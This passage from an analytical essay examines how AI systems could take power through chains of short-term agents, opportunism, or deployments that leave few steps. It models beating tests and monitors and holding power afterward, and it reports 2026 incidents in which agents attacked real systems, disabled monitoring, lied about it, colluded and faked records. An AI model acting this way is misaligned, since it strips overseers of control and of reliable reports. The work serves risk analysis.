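In the successful version, managers are willing to keep delegating. The first agent controls 10% of purchases, and each quarter's agent increases the share it inherits by 25% and leaves its permissions to its successor. After ten quarters, AI controls 93% of purchases. The managers then decide to take back some of that authority. The current agent would lose savings it cares about this quarter, so it locks them out, and by now the company can't buy anything without it. The process takes two and a half years, and no agent cares about anything more than three months away. The agents capture one company's purchasing department, but the same pattern could in principle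 occur in a government.

In the version that stalls, managers stop delegating after the fourth quarter, when AI controls 24% of purchases. After that, an agent can make progress only by replacing the system that staff control, which loses it 5 points immediately and gains it nothing until the next quarter. The fifth agent declines, and so does every later agent, because each faces the same choice. An agent that counted results over three quarters would replace the system.

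A chain therefore needs a goal horizon as long as its longest unrewarded stretch, not as long as the whole chain. In this example, a nine-month horizon would be enough for a project of any length, provided that every other step yielded enough reward within nine months to be worth taking.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a chain of short-term goals would probably fail at the first stage, when Agent-4 secretly designs a loyal successor. An agent that wanted only to do well at its current task would do better to build the successor the company asked for. The industrial build-up of 2028 and 2029 takes much longer but is easier to divide into short-term goals, because people want the factories and would reward each stage.

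Someone more patient can reward impatient agents for a step they would otherwise refuse. Railway investors, for example, paid workers every week to build lines that earned nothing for years. In the stalled example, the managers could reward the agent for replacing the staff's system if they thought it would save money later. They would then have a chance to notice what they were rewarding, though they might not understand how much power they were giving up. Agents could also pool their efforts, and Redwood Research expects very capable fitness-seekers to find a way to do this. But an agent that contributes today needs some assurance that it will be rewarded before its task ends.

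Supervision can motivate even short-term agents to show restraint for years. An employee who cares only about this month's pay may behave well for thirty years, because stealing in any month would cost them that month's pay. Similarly, an AI that earns a reward each day for good behaviour doesn't need a distant goal to keep behaving well.

This kind of restraint lasts only while misbehaviour seems likely to be punished soon. An impatient agent would take a small gain that might expose it later, which a patient plotter would pass up. Redwood Research expects people to notice fitness-seekers early, since these systems lose out by waiting and often don't care about being caught eventually. A chain of short-term agents would probably give people many warnings during a takeover that lasted years. If people responded only by training away the misbehaviour they caught, they could select for more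 patient agents.

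## Could an AI take power by seizing an opportunity, without a long-range plan?

An *opportunist* does its ordinary work, has a standing preference for more control, and acts on that preference only when a chance appears. Suppose the owner of the new house disappears, leaving the keys with a caretaker who has always wanted a house like it. The caretaker might move in and change the locks, even though he did nothing to create the opportunity.

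An opportunist wants the final result but doesn't work towards it until it comes within reach. The builder, who replans every Monday, works towards a finished house throughout. In a chain of short-term goals, nobody has to want the final result, just as the labourers don't have to want the house.

An AI opportunist would need little memory, because if training had given a model a preference for control, every copy would have that preference without any notes about a plan. It would also need little patience, because it would be doing its ordinary work while it waited. It would still need restraint, since an agent that grabbed every small advantage would soon get caught.

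An AI that prefers to have control might still have good reason to pass up a chance to take it. Some critics of takeover arguments point out that people already live alongside many powerful agents with different values, yet violent takeover attempts are rare. Trade and compromise usually offer more for less risk, and an AI might find the same even if a takeover would be easy. The usual reply is that people hold back partly because their rivals are about as strong as they are. An AI that could take power with little risk or effort would have less reason to hold back, and whether it could do so depends largely on how much control people have already given to AI systems.

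### How deployment shortens the plan

If AI systems already have wide access to code, money, infrastructure or weapons, an attempt to take power would require few further steps. How far ahead an AI would need to plan therefore depends on how it is deployed as well as on the model itself, as two invented examples illustrate.

In the first case, a company uses an AI to suggest changes to its software. The AI works in a temporary workspace, has no money and can't approve its own changes. To gain lasting control of anything important, it would need to complete fifty more steps, each depending on earlier ones. In the second, AI systems run a state's payments, power grid and military supplies, and the staff who used to run them have left. The AI systems would need to take three more steps: refuse an instruction to hand back control, lock out the people who could enforce it, and keep everything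 running.

Suppose each step takes a week and any failure ends the attempt.

| | Fifty steps left | Three steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 50 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Chance of success for an AI that gets 98% of steps right | 36% | 94% |
| Chance of success for an AI that gets 80% of steps right | 0.001% | 51% |
| Weight of the payoff if the AI's concern halves every 30 days | 0.03% | 62% |

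The less reliable AI does better with three steps left than the more reliable one does with fifty. Impatience also matters much less with so few steps. If ordinary work is again worth 1 to the AI and failure −1, power would have to be worth about 15,000 to the more reliable AI in the first deployment, but less than 2 in the second. People could therefore create a serious risk by giving a model more access, without changing the model itself.

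The other 47 steps were still necessary, but people took them openly and for their own reasons. Pinochet similarly benefited from an army that others had spent more than a century building.

Withholding access forces an AI to take steps toward power that it could otherwise skip. Carlsmith's 2021 report distinguishes between controlling an AI's options and controlling its incentives, using the example of a contractor called Bob. An employer can pay Bob without giving him access to the company's bank account, which removes the option of emptying it, and the law gives him a reason not to try. Both protections weaken if Bob is a good enough hacker. Likewise, a restriction that adds fifty steps for one model might add only ten for a more capable one.

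Three steps may also be too few, because an AI can have access to a system without controlling it. Large payments might need a person's approval, and different companies' models might run the power grid and the army. If those models had different goals, each would have to predict whether the others would join in, as Singh's colonels had to.

### Finding a real opportunity

An AI system will meet more opportunities to take power if it runs as more copies or for longer. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a real opportunity on a given day, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million copies will meet one that day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests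 had missed, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of whole runs.

The AI also has to recognise a real opportunity, and people can create false ones to test it. Suppose 99 of every 100 apparent opportunities are tests, and an AI can tell tests from real opportunities 90% of the time. For every 1,000 apparent opportunities, it would identify 9 of the 10 real ones but also mistake 99 of the 990 tests for real ones. If it acted on the first opportunity it judged to be real, there would be a 92% chance that it was a test and the AI would expose itself. An AI with a long-range plan could investigate further before acting, but an opportunistic one might have to decide before the chance disappeared.

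However, an opportunist may leave little for people to find before it acts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find such monitors very hard to beat, because the models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks. This protection works best against long plans, because an AI with three easy steps left might not need to write down anything suspicious.

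### Would weak planners try first?

Weaker AI systems come before stronger ones, so they will have the first opportunities to take power. Some writers on AI risk therefore expect weak systems to make the first takeover attempts, and perhaps the first successful one. The pressure to act before being replaced would make early attempts more likely.

One argument that opportunistic takeover attempts could be dangerous compares AI agents to chess programs. Human players tend to choose a couple of plans and stick with them, while a program may seem to pursue a different goal from one move to the next. Human armies need a simple strategy that many people can coordinate around, such as landing in northern France. An AI with a much larger working memory could keep a thousand partial plans going and follow whichever looked most promising. For example, it could prepare separately in many countries,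 although an alarm in one might alert the others.

One reply to the chess comparison is that it assumes planning takes an AI agent little effort. A chess program can change its plan on every move because it can examine thousands of positions a second in a game with known rules. Language-model agents are particularly weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first agents able to threaten humanity might need unusual effort to make good plans, and so plan less than people would.

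The evidence from early 2026 mostly supports this reply. METR found that agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would act than on software projects where progress was easy to verify. Agents have improved since then, but November tests on Epoch's own work suggest that judgment is still a weakness.

An AI that plans poorly is less likely to succeed, but it may still make an early attempt because it may also misjudge its chances. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of success and the AI would act only if it believed the chance was at least 30%. If it overestimates its chances that much once in every thousand times it considers an attempt, there is a 99% chance that it will have acted by the 5,000th time. Weak planners could therefore make the first attempts and nearly always fail, unless people had left them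 only a few easy steps.

### What agents did in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four cases in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run involved a single copy of Claude and about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

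The models hadn't planned for the open connection, but they used it to continue the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 realised its target was a real company and assumed the exercise included it. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a copy. It stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

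The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

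Anthropic attributes these cases to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. The models took an opening they hadn't planned for, as an opportunist would, but they were trying to finish an exercise. An AI that wanted power would have had more to gain from a real system than from a simulated one, but Mythos 5 stopped when it had clear evidence that the target was real, and Opus 4.7 was much less likely to go ahead when it had clues that an attack was unauthorised. A cautious power-seeker might also have stopped for fear of being caught, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the models weren't seeking power.

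Anthropic made this assessment of its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. An agent can also go undetected without trying to hide. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

In OpenAI's October cases, agents disabled monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. The agent treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching a workplace chat app as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent removed a monitor from a program to make the program match an example, then falsely denied removing it.

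OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The false denial makes these cases more worrying than Anthropic's, though an agent might lie to hide a mistake without wanting power.

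An agent that switches off a monitor can create an opportunity for another agent. If getting past that monitor was one of the 50 steps in the first deployment, the next agent has only 49 left. Careless agents could shorten the route to takeover in this way even if none of them wanted control.

In the most ambitious incident, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how an automated program would score their test, so that they could cheat undetected. Some sacrificed their own results to help the group, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done.

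These agents cooperated on projects that outlasted any one agent's run, so overreach by AI agents is no longer limited to one agent acting alone within a single task. Their shared aim was still to beat a test, and investigators found no evidence of a plan for lasting control. But the abilities they used, such as recruiting one another and falsifying records, would also be useful to an AI that wanted power.

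Earlier cases were milder. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, not counting tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, but in none did it effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. The finding about monitors no longer holds after OpenAI's October cases. The *Progress Report* adds that METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Companies may have missed or withheld worse cases, but the public record contains many cases of agents overstepping their limits and very little evidence that they have a lasting preference for control.

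### Could an opportunist keep what it took?

Even if an AI could seize power without a long plan, it might need one to keep that power. After the seizure, people would try to cut off its electricity, retake the data centres and build systems to replace it. The AI would have to keep its hardware running while dealing with other states and rival AI systems. Even after becoming head of government, Hitler needed about 18 months to secure his power.

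METR's early-2026 assessment of rogue deployments supports this objection, though it may already be out of date. METR concluded that the AI companies' agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down.

How hard it is to hold power depends on whether the risk of losing it falls over time. Suppose people have a 5% chance of retaking control in the first week. If that weekly risk stays the same, the AI has a 7% chance of keeping control for a year and will almost certainly lose it eventually. If the risk halves every four weeks as the AI strengthens its position, the AI has about a 67% chance of never losing control. People who make the objection doubt that an opportunist could reduce the risk fast enough.

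An AI that seized an opportunity to take power could wait until afterward to plan how to keep it. By then it would no longer need to hide, and it might control far more computing power. But it would still need to be able to plan. If it had succeeded only because a few easy steps remained, it might find keeping power too hard.

Another reply is that people's dependence on AI could do much to protect it from being switched off. In the second deployment, switching off the AI would also stop payments and electricity, so a government might hesitate for weeks or months. But until the AI could repair power stations and replace chips without people, workers could still disable it by refusing to cooperate.

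An AI might also strengthen its position before taking power openly. A small unauthorised group of agents inside an AI company could weaken the systems meant to detect it. The company would keep supplying chips and training better models, and the group could recruit those models to do planning that its first members couldn't. By the time the agents took power openly, the company and perhaps the government might already rely on them.

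This third route requires less of the first agents, but they would have to survive until better models arrived. If their risk of discovery were 5% each week, they would have about a 26% chance of lasting six months. The new models would also have to share the first agents' aims. Agents that worked towards control all that time would no longer be opportunists, even if they never planned more than a week ahead.

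The objection is therefore strong where people can still manage without the AI, because an opportunistic AI would have to start planning well almost immediately after seizing its chance. It is weaker where people depend on the AI, which would have as long to secure its position as they needed to replace it. A government that had kept its old payment system working might need only days to do so, while one that had dismissed everyone who knew how to run the old system might need years.
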